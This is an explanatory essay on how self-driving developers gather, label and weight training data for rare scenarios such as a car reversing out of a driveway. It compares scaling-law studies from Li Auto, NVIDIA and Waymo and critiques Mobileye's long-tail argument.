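If a scenario is too rare or dangerous to wait for, a developer can stage it. Waymo staged reversing cars at a former air base, following a method it had described earlier in *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015). A special team thought up odd situations and acted them out on a private track. In one test, people came out of a portable toilet beside the road, sometimes slowly and sometimes in a sudden leap, while the team varied the car's position, distance and speed. Engineers then changed details in simulation, such as the pedestrian's height or the angle of their run.

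For the driveway, a team might try four speeds for the self-driving car, four distances at which the other car starts to move, three reversing speeds and three positions in the lane. That makes 144 runs, or 12 hours of work at five minutes a run. Adding six types of vehicle and four lighting conditions brings the total to 3,456 runs and 288 hours, not counting time spent waiting for rain. Teams therefore have to choose a small part of these combinations.

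Staging is useful because the team can collect a scene without software having to recognise it first. Even if every trigger misses pickups with boats, a test driver can reverse one out from behind a hedge 50 times. Because the team controls the scene, it also knows exactly when the driver selected reverse and when the wheels began to turn, which a passing camera may not show.

Tesla's Elluswamy argued in 2025 that rare events are hard to stage because the surroundings and every vehicle's speed would have to be right. That is a fair point about a motorway pile-up, but a single car leaving a driveway is much easier to reproduce. Tesla also has a commercial interest in making data from customers' cars seem irreplaceable.

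Staged examples of cars backing out of driveways tend to reuse the same few drivers, vehicles and fake driveways. A network may learn to expect a car to back out when it is parked beside a grey hangar at the test site. Test drivers also know that a self-driving car is coming, so they may reverse more steadily than someone who is late for work and hasn't looked.

### Labelling clips with hindsight

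The collected clips still need labels. Motional's *Technically speaking offline perception* calls labelling by hand slow and costly, and a large fleet produces far too many clips to label that way. Developers now do much of the labelling with software that runs after the drive.

This software can also use later frames, which the car on the road doesn't have yet. Tesla's patent *Generating ground truth for machine learning from time series elements* describes how software works out the path a neighbouring vehicle actually followed from a series of images, then attaches that path to a single earlier image. A network trained on such pairs learns to predict from the earlier image what the vehicle will do, including whether it will cut in.

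For a car that leaves a driveway, the same method could work in four steps:

1. The software tracks the hatchback through the whole clip, correcting for the recording car's own movement so that each position is fixed on the ground.
2. It finds the first frame in which the hatchback moves backwards.
3. It labels the frames from the three seconds before that as "about to reverse". At ten frames per second, this gives 30 labelled frames.
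4. It attaches the hatchback's later positions to each frame, so that the network can also learn which way the car will turn.

The clip has to start well before the hatchback moves. If a trigger fires only once the hatchback is in the road, the recording car must have the previous few seconds in memory, or the most useful frames will be missing. Tesla's clips from 2021 lasted 45 seconds to a minute and included location and motion data as well as video, according to CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot team refines an unfathomable amount of data* (2021).

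Later frames also help when something blocks the view. In an example from the notes on HackMD, a cloud of dust hid objects, but Tesla's software could still label them because it could track them before and after the cloud. A passing van that hides the hatchback for half a second poses the same kind of problem.

Hindsight can also produce labels that the network can't infer from the frames it sees. Suppose a tall hedge hides the hatchback until it reaches the pavement. Because the car comes out in later frames, the software labels the earlier ones "about to reverse", although they show only a hedge. Training on many such frames could teach the network to brake for hedges. It might be reasonable to slow down a little at a blind driveway, but the image doesn't show that a car is about to come out.

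One solution is to label only the frames that show the event. For WOD-E2E, human labellers watched each whole clip, then looked for the earliest moment when the critical event was visible in the camera images. They usually chose a frame in which the recording car was just starting to respond, for example by braking or changing lanes. People are slower than software at this, but they can tell whether a white patch behind leaves is a reversing lamp. Dynamically Typed describes a similar division of labour at Tesla, where large networks produced the first labels and people corrected them.

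### Why collected examples tend to be easy ones

A trigger for reversing cars can flag only those it recognises, so it will do best on cars like those in its first few hundred examples, which are likely to be ordinary cars in clear view. The developer wants more examples of the situations that its network handles badly, but a trigger built on that network's intermediate layers may also do badly in them.

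A calculation shows how much this can distort a collection. Suppose customers' cars pass 500,000 cars in driveways, and 1,000 of these back out. The reversing car is easy to recognise in 800 cases and hard to recognise in the other 200, because of a trailer, a hedge or heavy rain at dusk.

*Illustration only: all the figures are invented.*

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases uploaded | 720 of 800 | 776 of 800 |
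| Hard cases uploaded | 40 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Parked cars uploaded by mistake | 499 | 4,990 |
| Hard cases as a share of reversing clips | 5% | 11% |
| Reversing clips as a share of all uploads | 60% | 15% |

Hard cases make up one in five reversing cars on the road, but only one in 19 in the clips collected with the strict threshold. Loosening the threshold brings in more hard cases, but reviewers must then watch nearly five times as many clips, most of which show a parked car.

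Karpathy acknowledges in the patent that a trigger trained on a few hundred examples may miss an object from some angles. He proposes that once enough cars have reported something at one location, the central server could instruct every passing car to upload its images, whatever the trigger's score. At a busy driveway, this would collect views from awkward angles and in bad light as well as the easy ones. It wouldn't help at a driveway where a hedge hides every car, because too few passing cars would report anything there.

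Developers can also write a trigger for the hard version of a scenario once they know about it. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Karpathy's team worked on stop signs partly hidden by foliage after finding that Tesla's system struggled with them. The 40 hard driveway cases in the table could serve as the starting set for a second trigger. This works well for pickups with trailers if the 40 cases include a few of them, but if they include none, developers may not realise that they are missing.

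The bias is more dangerous when it also affects the test data. Elluswamy said in 2025 that Tesla also uses its data collection to build a "balanced, fully covering" set of situations for evaluation. That is better than testing on random driving, most of which is uneventful. But if the same triggers choose both the training clips and the test clips, any type of vehicle they miss will be absent from both, and the model can get an excellent score without being trained or tested on it.

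Engineers miss fewer cases when they search for an outcome rather than an appearance. A pickup behind a hedge at dusk is hard to recognise while it is still in the driveway, but easy to detect three seconds later, when it is standing across the lane. A query for any vehicle that has entered the road from a driveway will therefore find many cases that a trigger based on white reversing lights would miss. It will still miss a driver who starts to reverse, sees the recording car and stops on the pavement, as well as any vehicle the detector never registers.

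### Disagreements, hard braking and takeovers

Developers don't rely only on recognising the scenario, which is a good answer to the worry about easy examples. If a driver brakes hard or swerves, something has probably happened, whether or not software can identify it. Karpathy lists braking, sharp steering and switching off the automated system among the conditions that can control recording. Motional picks problem scenarios from its logs by looking for brake taps, swerves and moments when a safety driver took over.

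In the driveway illustration, the strict threshold missed 160 hard cases. A braking trigger needs no examples of reversing cars, and if the driver braked hard in a quarter of the missed cases, it would add 40 clips and double the number of hard cases in the collection.

These signals are noisy, because people also brake for speed cameras and take over when they change their mind about where to go. Tesla now asks drivers to choose a reason on the screen after they intervene, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*. This should make the clips easier to sort, though a driver who has just avoided a collision may be too distracted to choose carefully.

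A hard-braking trigger also favors clips of drivers who reacted late. An attentive driver who notices someone getting into the pickup may lift off the accelerator early and never need to brake hard. This is the better example for imitation learning, but the trigger would miss it. A comparison in shadow mode is more likely to record it, because the model's planned speed would differ from the driver's.

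Motional finds perception failures by comparing two systems. It runs its large offline system over the same recordings as the smaller system in the car, and collects every object that only the offline system detected. This finds failures even when nobody braked and no incident occurred. But it can't find objects that both systems miss, such as a boat behind a pickup, and models that learned from similar data may well miss the same objects.

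The most direct way to find what all these methods miss is to have people watch a random sample of unflagged clips, but this is expensive. With the strict threshold, about 240 reversing cars are among the nearly 499,000 unflagged passes, or roughly one in 2,100. To find 30 of them, reviewers would have to watch more than 60,000 clips. Software could reduce that number by discarding clips in which it detects nothing leaving a driveway, but it would also discard clips of vehicles it cannot detect.

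## What extra examples of a scenario gain

Suppose a developer has 100,000 training clips, and 200 of them show a car reversing out of a driveway. The simplest way to increase the influence of those 200 on training is oversampling, which means using each of them several times. With 25 copies of each, the 200 clips become 5,000, and their share of the training data rises from 0.2% to 4.8%.

Loss weighting leaves the set of clips unchanged and multiplies the error on each reversing clip by 25. Over a long training run, it pushes the network in the same direction as oversampling, but less evenly. A training batch of 512 clips contains one reversing clip on average, and more than a third of batches contain none, so loss weighting produces occasional large corrections. With oversampling, a typical batch contains about 24 reversing clips, so the corrections are steadier.

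Both methods give driveways more influence on the average error that training minimises. If the network's error is 1 on ordinary clips and 10 on reversing clips, halving the error on reversing clips lowers the plain average by only 1% but the oversampled average by 17%.

By the same arithmetic, oversampling can make a change look like an improvement when it makes the car's driving worse overall. Suppose a change to the network halves the error on reversing clips but raises the error in ordinary driving. On the plain average, this counts as an improvement only if the ordinary-driving error rises by less than about 1%. On the oversampled average, it counts as one even if that error rises by 24%, although ordinary driving is still 99.8% of what the car will encounter.

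### Memorising clips and forgetting other scenarios

If training runs through the oversampled data ten times, the network trains on each reversing clip 250 times. A large network can then memorize the clips. It may correctly predict that the blue hatchback beside the tall hedge will back out, without having learned what a reversing car looks like in general. Engineers can detect this by testing the network on clips from other driveways that were held out of training. If the error keeps falling on the training clips but not on the held-out clips, more repetition isn't helping.

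*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) trained two published end-to-end planners, SparseDrive and UniAD, on 100 ordinary recorded scenes and 100 generated ones in which another car is on a collision course. Each generated scene was paired with a path that avoids the collision. In a separate closed-loop test, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, a large gain from so few examples. UniAD improved only modestly in that test, despite substantial open-loop gains.

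The 100 scenes came from only 39 recordings. SparseDrive's closed-loop results peaked after two passes through the data and then got worse. The 28.2% is for the two-pass version, so it may slightly overstate the benefit. The team also gave SparseDrive nine new candidate paths taken from the generated scenes, which may account for some of the gain.

Performance can decline in a similar way with reinforcement learning. In *MindDrive* (2025), a driving model performed best after two rounds of training in simulation, and further rounds cut its success rate from 55% to 45%. The paper attributes the drop to the model overfitting to recent experience and forgetting what it had learned earlier.

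Forgetting happens because a network uses the same adjustable numbers for many scenarios, so changing them for driveways can spoil its behaviour at junctions. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) measures this in vision-language models, general-purpose networks that handle images and text, after further training on driving data. Its benchmark contains 900,000 question-and-answer pairs about rare scenes. The paper argues that any such training can erode the general knowledge that is the main reason for using these models in rare situations.

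Even a planner with hand-written rules can get worse at regular driving when engineers tune it for hard scenarios. The planner in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) initially collided in 68.6% of hard scenarios and 4.6% of regular ones. Tuning its settings on both kinds together greatly reduced collisions in the hard scenarios but made regular driving worse. Using separate settings for hard scenarios avoided this problem, but the car then has to recognise when to switch.

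Developers therefore keep regression tests, fixed sets of scenes that they rerun on each new version to look for failures that the old version didn't have. Waymo engineers regularly run planners under development through recorded scenes in simulation, as Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues describe in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022). A small change in the total number of failures can hide larger changes in which scenes fail. If the total rises from 20 to 22 in 1,000 scenes, the new version may have fixed 15 old failures and introduced 17 new ones. Engineers can then check what the 17 have in common, such as a parked car that the new version wrongly predicts will reverse.

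### Li Auto's four million demonstrations

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto and CASIA, an automation institute in Beijing, directly tested the effect of adding training examples of chosen scenarios (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). The team collected about 4 million demonstrations, or 30,000 hours of driving. Each demonstration pairs camera and lidar data with the path a human driver took. The team sorted the demonstrations into 23 scenario types using map data, the car's motion and the positions of other road users.

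They then trained the same end-to-end model on sets of increasing size, from 10,000 demonstrations to 4 million. In open-loop tests, they measured the average distance between the path the model predicted for the next six seconds and the path the driver took. After normalising this error, they fitted a power law:

error = 0.6833 × X^(−0.188)

X is the number of demonstrations. The exponent determines how quickly more data helps. To halve the error, a developer has to multiply X by some factor k:

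k^(−0.188) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/0.188) ≈ 40

Doubling the data lowers the error by only 12%, so halving the error takes about 40 times the data, or 1.2 million hours when starting from 30,000. The fit is close, with a correlation of −0.963, but it uses only five models, too few to show whether the curve would keep falling or flatten out.

Zheng and colleagues next kept the total at 2 million demonstrations but included more from two scenario types that the model handled badly. Judging by their labels, one is a lane change towards a side road and the other is a move from a side road onto a main road.

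| Scenario type | Demonstrations | Path error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change towards a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 | |
| | 7,218 (+45%) | 0.711 | −9.7% |
| | 21,836 (+339%) | 0.529 | −32.9% |
| Side road to main road | 643 | 0.786 | |
| | 1,485 (+131%) | 0.653 | −16.9% |
| | 2,569 (+300%) | 0.593 | −22.8% |

The paper summarises these results as a cut of 9.7% to 16.9% from doubling the examples and 22.8% to 32.9% from quadrupling them. The "doubling" was an increase of 45% for one type and 131% for the other, while the "quadrupling" was closer to fourfold. The 32.9% figure also seems to be an error, because a fall from 0.786 to 0.593 is 24.6%.

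Based on the actual counts, each doubling of a type's examples cut the error on that type by about 13% to 17%. This is only a little better than the 12% from doubling all the data, but it takes far fewer new examples. About 17,000 extra examples cut the error on the lane change by a third. According to the general power law, cutting the average error by a third would take more than eight times the data, or nearly 15 million extra demonstrations. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of targeted data, since the 15 million would improve many scenarios and the 17,000 mainly one.

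There are other reasons for caution. The team chose the two types because the model did badly on them, and some of those poor results may have been bad luck that retraining would have removed even without the extra examples. The tests were also open-loop. The results don't cover the other 21 types, so some of those may have got worse, though probably not by much, because the extra examples replaced less than 1% of the training data.

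Zheng and colleagues ran closed-loop tests of the models trained on different amounts of general data. They rebuilt 100 recorded scenes as realistic simulations and scored each model on safety, comfort, traffic rules, efficiency and navigation. Efficiency and navigation improved steadily with more data. Compliance with traffic rules improved erratically. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

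The team thinks that once a predicted path is close to the human one, further small corrections seldom affect safety. They suggest changing the mix of scenarios instead of just adding data. This explanation is plausible, but the open-loop and closed-loop tests used different scenes, and the team acknowledges that it hadn't made the two settings comparable. The closed-loop test had only 100 scenes, so it may also have included too few difficult situations to show further progress.

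### New combinations of familiar situations

Extra examples would be more useful if they also helped in scenarios missing from the training data. To test this, Zheng and colleagues removed two of the 23 scenario types from training: steering round an obstacle at motorway speed, and waiting in a queue to turn. They also excluded any test scene that belonged to more than one type.

With 50,000 demonstrations, the model's paths were worse in the two scenario types missing from its training than in similar types it had trained on. The gap narrowed quickly as the data grew to 700,000 and then 2 million demonstrations. The model eventually did better at steering round obstacles on the motorway than in the similar scenarios it had trained on. The team concludes that the model had combined two skills, driving fast and steering round obstacles at low speed.

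This is good evidence that some training does carry over to rare situations, contrary to the assumption in the derivations by Mobileye and by Liu and Feng. But the test covered only two combinations, both made of common parts, and it was open-loop. A model can stay close to the human path on average and still pass too near an obstacle, because the average gives no extra weight to the moment of closest approach.

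This evidence suggests that a network trained on cars backing out of driveways and pickups towing trailers forward might cope with a pickup backing a boat trailer into the road. However, a reversing trailer swings in the opposite direction to the steering, and neither set of examples shows this movement, so the network might not be able to infer it from them.

### NVIDIA's and Waymo's scaling studies

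Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a simple end-to-end model on sets of recordings, each twice the size of the last, from 16 to 8,192 hours (*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2025). The model predicted a path for the next three seconds from a camera image, the car's current motion and a navigation command. The sets kept roughly the same mix of roads and conditions, so the study measures the value of more data in general.

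NVIDIA's error curve has a steeper exponent than Li Auto's (about −0.4 versus −0.188), but it also includes a floor, an error that would remain even with unlimited data. By 8,192 hours, the model was within about 7% of that floor. Naumann and colleagues estimate that improving its final predicted position by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, while a 3% improvement would take 29,000 and a 5% improvement 273,000. These estimates are probably optimistic, because a curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an accuracy that actually took 8,192.

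A larger network, with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million, matched the earlier accuracy using about 3,000 hours of data, or 63% less. For lane changes, it needed 78% less. Part of the apparent limit on the value of more data therefore came from the small network's size. Size matters for targeted data too, because a network that is too small may be unable to learn driveways without getting worse at something else.

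The closed-loop results were much worse. Naumann and colleagues tested two motorway scenarios with little traffic, where the model mainly had to stay on the road. The average distance it drove before leaving the road levelled off at about one kilometre after 256 hours of training data. The team partly blames drift, which open-loop tests can't detect. A model that leaves the motorway about every kilometre is far from ready for customers, so the plateau may not be a good guide to how much more data would improve a mature system.

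Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, obtained a more encouraging result at Waymo. They trained 84 models of different sizes using 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The models' input was the positions and speeds of road users, the road layout and the state of traffic lights, rather than camera images. From this, they predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

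Baniodeh and colleagues increased data, network size and computing power together. They found that the best use of ten times the computing power is a network about four times larger and a dataset nearly three times larger. They then adapted the models to follow a route and let them drive through 30-second simulated scenes. A model failed if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The number of failures fell as training increased, in line with the open-loop results.

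*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also notes this agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results when it compares the Waymo study with the other two. The agreement may have several causes. Waymo's models received clean descriptions of the scene, so unrealistic simulated images couldn't affect them. The study also compared models of one design, while many earlier comparisons mixed designs. Its definition of failure includes departing from human progress, which is close to what imitation learning trains a model to avoid. The result would be stronger if the team had reported collisions alone.

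Waymo's error curves also flatten towards a constant. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the limited dataset, overlapping examples and simplified scene descriptions cause this, but they don't know whether some of the remaining error comes from unpredictable human behaviour. They also leave open whether training on more difficult scenes would let a model learn more from less data.

### Choosing clips for what they add

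Waymo had already found some evidence that it would. Bronstein and colleagues had over 14,000 hours of driving, cut into more than 5 million ten-second segments. In a sample, about half the segments showed no other road users moving, and another quarter showed some moving, but not necessarily close enough to matter.

The team used simulations that Waymo was already running. They took 5,600 recorded segments in which a planner under development had caused a collision or near miss in simulation, and 80,000 in which it hadn't. They trained a small network on these segments to score how difficult a segment was likely to be. They then sorted the training segments into ten equal groups by score and drew more examples from the difficult groups.

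Bronstein and colleagues report that a planner trained this way on 10% of the data had 15% fewer collisions and followed its route 14% better than one trained on all of it. They tested the planners in simulation on both randomly chosen driving and difficult scenes, and these gains are from the random set. So extra practice on difficult scenes doesn't have to make ordinary driving worse. However, all the planners trained for the same number of steps, so the one with the full dataset may have spent too little time on the difficult segments to benefit fully from them.

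Difficulty alone isn't a reliable guide to which clips are useful. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) compared several ways to choose training clips from a public dataset. Adding 4,000 clips that the model was least certain about raised a driving score from 72.0 to 73.5, while adding 4,000 randomly chosen clips raised it to 80.4. The paper doesn't establish why, but the uncertain clips may include many situations where several actions are equally good, which would teach the model little.

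Their own method, MOSAIC, estimates what each kind of clip will add before choosing the mix. In the main experiment it works as follows:

1. It groups the available clips by city (Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore and Las Vegas) and ranks the clips within each group by the model's score on them.
2. It runs small training trials with extra clips from each city.
3. It fits a curve to each city's results, with one number for the total possible gain and another for how quickly the gain runs out.
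4. It adds clips one at a time, always from the city whose next clip promises the largest gain.

MOSAIC first selected clips from Boston and Singapore, then switched to Pittsburgh as extra clips from those two cities helped less. It selected few clips from Las Vegas until late. With 4,000 clips it reached a score of 84.3, and it matched random selection with over 80% fewer clips. On a second dataset that already consisted of interesting scenes, it needed about 60% to 70% fewer.

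Dimlioglu and colleagues also tried a simpler version that ignored the groups and just added the clips with the lowest scores. It performed about as well as MOSAIC up to about 800 clips, then did worse. This suggests that a developer should stop adding driveway clips once their benefit fades, even if driveways remain difficult. But MOSAIC, like ordinary training, optimises an average, so adding clips of a scenario that is rare in the test scenes would seem to gain little, even if the scenario is dangerous.

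### Mobileye's theorem

Mobileye makes the most general argument for targeted data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argued in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples than a modular system. Their latest argument, from May 2026, is about how slowly a system learns to handle rare situations.

It starts from their earlier conclusion that a type of situation making up a share p of the data takes about 1/(d·p²) training steps to learn, where d is the number of input dimensions. Their companion proof turns this into a rate of improvement:

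1. Rank the rare types from most to least common, and assume that the share of type i is proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1. A smaller β means a heavier tail.
2. After T steps, the network has learned the types whose share is above roughly 1/√(dT). The rank of the last type it has learned is therefore about (dT)^(1/(2β)).
3. The remaining error is the combined share of all the rarer types, which is about i^(1−β) for a network that has learned the first i.
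4. Putting these together, the error shrinks in proportion to T^(−α), where α = (β−1)/(2β).

α is 0.25 when β is 2, but only 0.1 when β is 1.25. As β approaches 1, α approaches zero and extra data brings almost no improvement.

*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) concludes from an exponent of 0.1 that cutting the loss from 10^(−2) to 10^(−6) would require 10^40 times as much data, which is more than any company will ever collect. The loss falls by a factor of 10,000, so the data must grow by a factor of 10,000^(1/0.1).

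The arithmetic is right, but the figure depends heavily on the exponent. With Li Auto's 0.188, the factor would be about 10^21, which is still hopeless but 19 orders of magnitude smaller. The choice of loss also matters. Li Auto measures error as a distance, and nobody needs to predict a human driver's path 10,000 times more closely, because a car 20 centimetres from that path is usually just as safe. Developers need to make dangerous failures much rarer, and none of the scaling studies shows how failure rates in real traffic change with the amount of data.

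The exponent of 0.1 comes from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's summary of scaling laws for language models, which leaves out the constant for error that no amount of data can remove. Baniodeh and colleagues include this constant in the same kind of law. Omitting it usually makes the exponent look smaller, because the exponent then also has to account for the curve flattening as it nears that remaining error.

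The theorem's proof is also not fully rigorous. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyse a network with one hidden layer, in a made-up task where 90% of examples are of one common type and have labels chosen by coin toss. They estimate the sizes of the useful and random movements without proving exact bounds. They also assume the random movements accumulate freely, although training might push a number back once it had drifted far enough to affect common examples. They conjecture that deep networks would do even worse.

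A slow rate of improvement also doesn't show that Mobileye's mechanism is the cause. If random movements played no part, and a network just needed to see each type a fixed number of times, the exponent would be (β−1)/β, twice as large as in Mobileye's formula. A heavy tail alone could then produce slow learning. Li Auto's 0.188 fits Mobileye's formula if β is about 1.6 and the simpler explanation if β is about 1.23. We can't tell which is right without measuring how often scenarios occur.

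### Scenario boosting and Meteor

The stronger part of Mobileye's case is its complaint about averages. If a car reliably fails to recognise a fallen motorcyclist in the road, the failure hardly affects the average loss, but it will recur whenever similar conditions do. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to minimise the loss on the worst scenario instead:

minimise over models: the largest, over scenarios s, of the average loss on variations of s

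They call this scenario boosting, after boosting, an older method that repeatedly gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong. Ordinary boosting can perform badly when an example has the wrong label, because the model keeps failing on that example and the example's weight keeps growing. Averaging the loss over a scenario's variations reduces this risk. If one clip in 500 has a wrong label and a loss of 100, it adds only 0.2 to the scenario's average.

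Suppose one model has an error of 1 in ordinary driving and 10 in driveways, while another has 1.2 and 5. If driveways make up 0.2% of the data, the average errors are 1.02 and 1.21, so ordinary training selects the first model. Scenario boosting selects the second because its worst error is 5 instead of 10. The second model is probably the better choice if driveway errors cause crashes and the extra error in ordinary driving makes the ride slightly less smooth. It may be the worse choice if the extra error is in keeping a safe distance from cyclists.

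Focusing training on the worst scenario also has problems. Some scenarios may be nearly impossible, such as a car shooting out from behind a wall at the last moment, and training could concentrate on these without making progress. The result also depends on how narrowly people define scenarios. "A car backs out of a driveway" might have an acceptable average even if "a pickup backs a boat out of a driveway at dusk" doesn't. As descriptions get narrower, each scenario eventually contains only a few clips, and labelling errors become a serious problem again.

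Meteor is Mobileye's tool for finding these scenarios. It searches a database of driving clips in which a vision-language model has described each clip in about 120 words and scored it for properties such as visibility and rarity. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua explain how it would test an idea about half-hidden pedestrians:

1. Meteor examines a failure and proposes a cause. In this case, the driving model seems to need a visible head, torso and legs, and gives too little weight to a person when something hides one of them.
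2. It writes search queries for similar clips, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
3. It retrieves matching clips, ranks them and selects the most informative.
4. It runs the driving model on the selected clips. If the loss is significantly worse than average, Meteor accepts the hypothesis.
5. It passes the clips on for training. If there are too few real ones, Mobileye can generate variations.

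This is a sensible way to turn one failure into a training set, but the test in step 4 doesn't show that missing legs cause the higher loss, because half-hidden pedestrians are harder for almost any system to detect. A better test would compare them with equally hidden pedestrians at the same distance whose legs are visible. Selecting "informative" clips before the test could also bias the result if those clips tend to be difficult.

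In the driveway case, Meteor might generate the hypothesis that a model fails to recognise reversing vehicles when it can't detect their lamps. To test this, engineers would want to compare those vehicles with a matched set whose lamps are visible, at similar distances and in similar light. If the model missed vehicles in both sets equally often, adding clips with hidden lamps would address the wrong weakness.

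Mobileye sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems and presents Meteor as a reason to prefer its approach. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a similar search for small, low objects on the road, and says the tool can "rapidly improve performance where it matters most". It doesn't report how much performance improved, and neither do the two posts by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua. Mobileye could provide good evidence by publishing error rates before and after training for several scenarios, including the ones it didn't target.

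### General scaling and targeted data

The case for targeted data is strongest when developers already know about a weakness. In Li Auto's experiment, thousands of well-chosen examples achieved what the general trend suggests would take millions. Bronstein et al. and Dimlioglu et al. also got better driving from less data. All of these results are from simulation or open-loop tests, but the studies used different models and ways of choosing clips, so the basic finding is probably sound.

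Targeted data takes more work to collect than the number of training clips suggests, because developers have to find the clips. If one recording in 400 showed the lane change that Li Auto studied, about its share of the starting set, a developer would have to search nearly 7 million recordings to find 17,000 more examples. Triggers and scenario mining make that search easier and save a great deal of uploading, labelling and computing, but they don't reduce the amount of driving needed to encounter the scenario.

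General data has the advantage that nobody needs to know which scenarios are missing. It can contain an empty car rolling down a drive, even if no engineer has thought of one. Li Auto's test of new combinations suggests that a broad mix also helps a model in situations it hasn't trained on. Targeted data depends on this broad base too, since Li Auto added its extra examples to a model already learning from 2 million demonstrations. The same examples might help a model much less if it hadn't learned to recognise lanes and vehicles.

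It therefore makes sense to scale up the general data and network while the gains are worthwhile, and to use targeted data for weaknesses that tests or incidents reveal. Mobileye is right that waiting for general data to fix a known, dangerous failure would be a mistake. But it doesn't follow that general scaling has stopped being useful, and Waymo's closed-loop results suggest that it hasn't.

If error on cars reversing out of driveways fell at the same rate as in the two scenarios Li Auto studied, halving it would take roughly 13 to 30 times as many driveway examples. A developer with 1,000 clips would need 13,000 to 30,000.

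Even then, the halved error would be an average over all driveway clips, most of which show easy cases. Suppose 95% of the clips show ordinary cars in clear view, with an error of 1, and 5% show vehicles that are hard to recognise, with an error of 5. Halving the error on the ordinary cars would lower the scenario's average by about 40%, but the network would be no better at recognising the hard vehicles, such as a pickup with a boat.

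## Gaps in vehicle type, lighting and road condition

A developer can have thousands of clips of cars reversing out of driveways and still have none of a pickup backing a boat out in the snow. Each clip shows one combination of vehicle type, lighting, road surface and other conditions, and the number of possible combinations multiplies with each condition considered.

### 2,400 versions of one scenario

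Five factors could change how a reversing vehicle looks or moves.

*Illustration only: this is one possible list of factors and values.*

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Hatchback, saloon, estate, SUV, people carrier, pickup, van, motorhome, car with a caravan, pickup with a boat trailer | 10 |
| Light | Daylight, dusk or dawn, night with street lamps, night without them | 4 |
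| Weather and surface | Dry, wet, heavy rain, fog, snow or ice | 5 |
| Part of the vehicle hidden from view | None, less than half, more than half, all until it moves | 4 |
| Driveway | Level, sloping down to the road, climbing to the road | 3 |

This list gives 10 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 2,400 combinations. Coverage is the share of them that a dataset contains.

Real clips bunch together in common combinations. If a developer's 5,000 clips were spread evenly, each of the 2,400 combinations would have about two. Suppose instead that the factors vary independently and that, within each factor, the most common value accounts for half the clips, the next for a quarter and so on, with the two rarest values equal. The 5,000 clips would then cover 886 combinations on average, or 37%, and the most common combination alone would have 156 clips. Another 5,000 clips would raise the average only to 1,117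 combinations, because most of them would repeat common combinations. Oversampling wouldn't raise it, because it reuses the same clips.

Each missing combination is very rare, and if the clips are a fair sample of the road, all of them together account for only about 7% of the cars that back out. A network that can handle estates in rain and hatchbacks in fog can probably handle an estate in fog without having trained on one, and Li Auto's experiment gave some evidence that models combine familiar skills in this way. The gaps are more worrying where conditions interact. For example, a car's lamps reflect brightly off a wet road at night, and a network can't learn about that reflection from clips of wet days and dry nights.

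### Three hours of residential streets, at night, on snow

Companies rarely publish the make-up of their private driving data, but Naumann and colleagues did so for the 8,192 hours in NVIDIA's scaling study. About 8% of the data comes from residential roads, 9% from night-time and 5% from roads with snow or ice. If these were independent, the share with all three would be

0.08 × 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.00036

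or 0.036%, which is 2.9 hours. At 30 km/h, a car covers about 55 miles in that time. With the figures used earlier for illustration (50 cars in driveways per mile, and one in 500 backing out), those miles would include five or six reversing cars. The chance that one of them is towing a boat is small.

Naumann and colleagues matched these shares to real-world driving and kept the same mix in their test data, which is sensible for measuring average performance. But they aimed for a test set of only 2% of the data, about 170 hours, which would contain less than four minutes of residential driving at night on snow. A model could fail throughout those minutes with almost no effect on its score.

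The real amount may be higher than 2.9 hours, because snow falls mostly in winter, when nights are long, and stays on side streets after ploughs have cleared the motorways. The amount may be lower if people stay at home on snowy nights or test drivers work mainly by day. The three percentages alone are consistent with anything from zero to 410 hours. The upper limit assumes that all the driving on snow took place on residential streets at night. NVIDIA could find the real amount by counting the hours in which all three conditions occur together.

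### What public datasets contain

In *CROWD*, Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy (2026) compare 30 driving datasets with their own dataset of YouTube dashcam videos. The table shows a selection.

| Dataset | Where | Hours | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 6 | Day |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 5.6 | Day and night |
| Waymo Open Dataset (perception) | San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View | 11.3 | Day and night |
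| BDD100K | New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other US regions | 1,111 | Day and night |
| nuPlan | Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore | 1,200 | Not specified |
| NVIDIA Physical AI | 25 countries | 1,727 | Day and night |
| CROWD | 238 countries and territories | 36,204 | Day and night |

In *A Comprehensive Review on Traffic Datasets and Simulators for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sarker, Maples and Li (2024) criticise the 2012 KITTI dataset for covering only German cities, in mostly ideal weather. Newer datasets tend to be much broader. But one described as "day and night" can have almost any split between the two, and Alam and colleagues mark the lighting as "not specified" for 12 of the 30 datasets.

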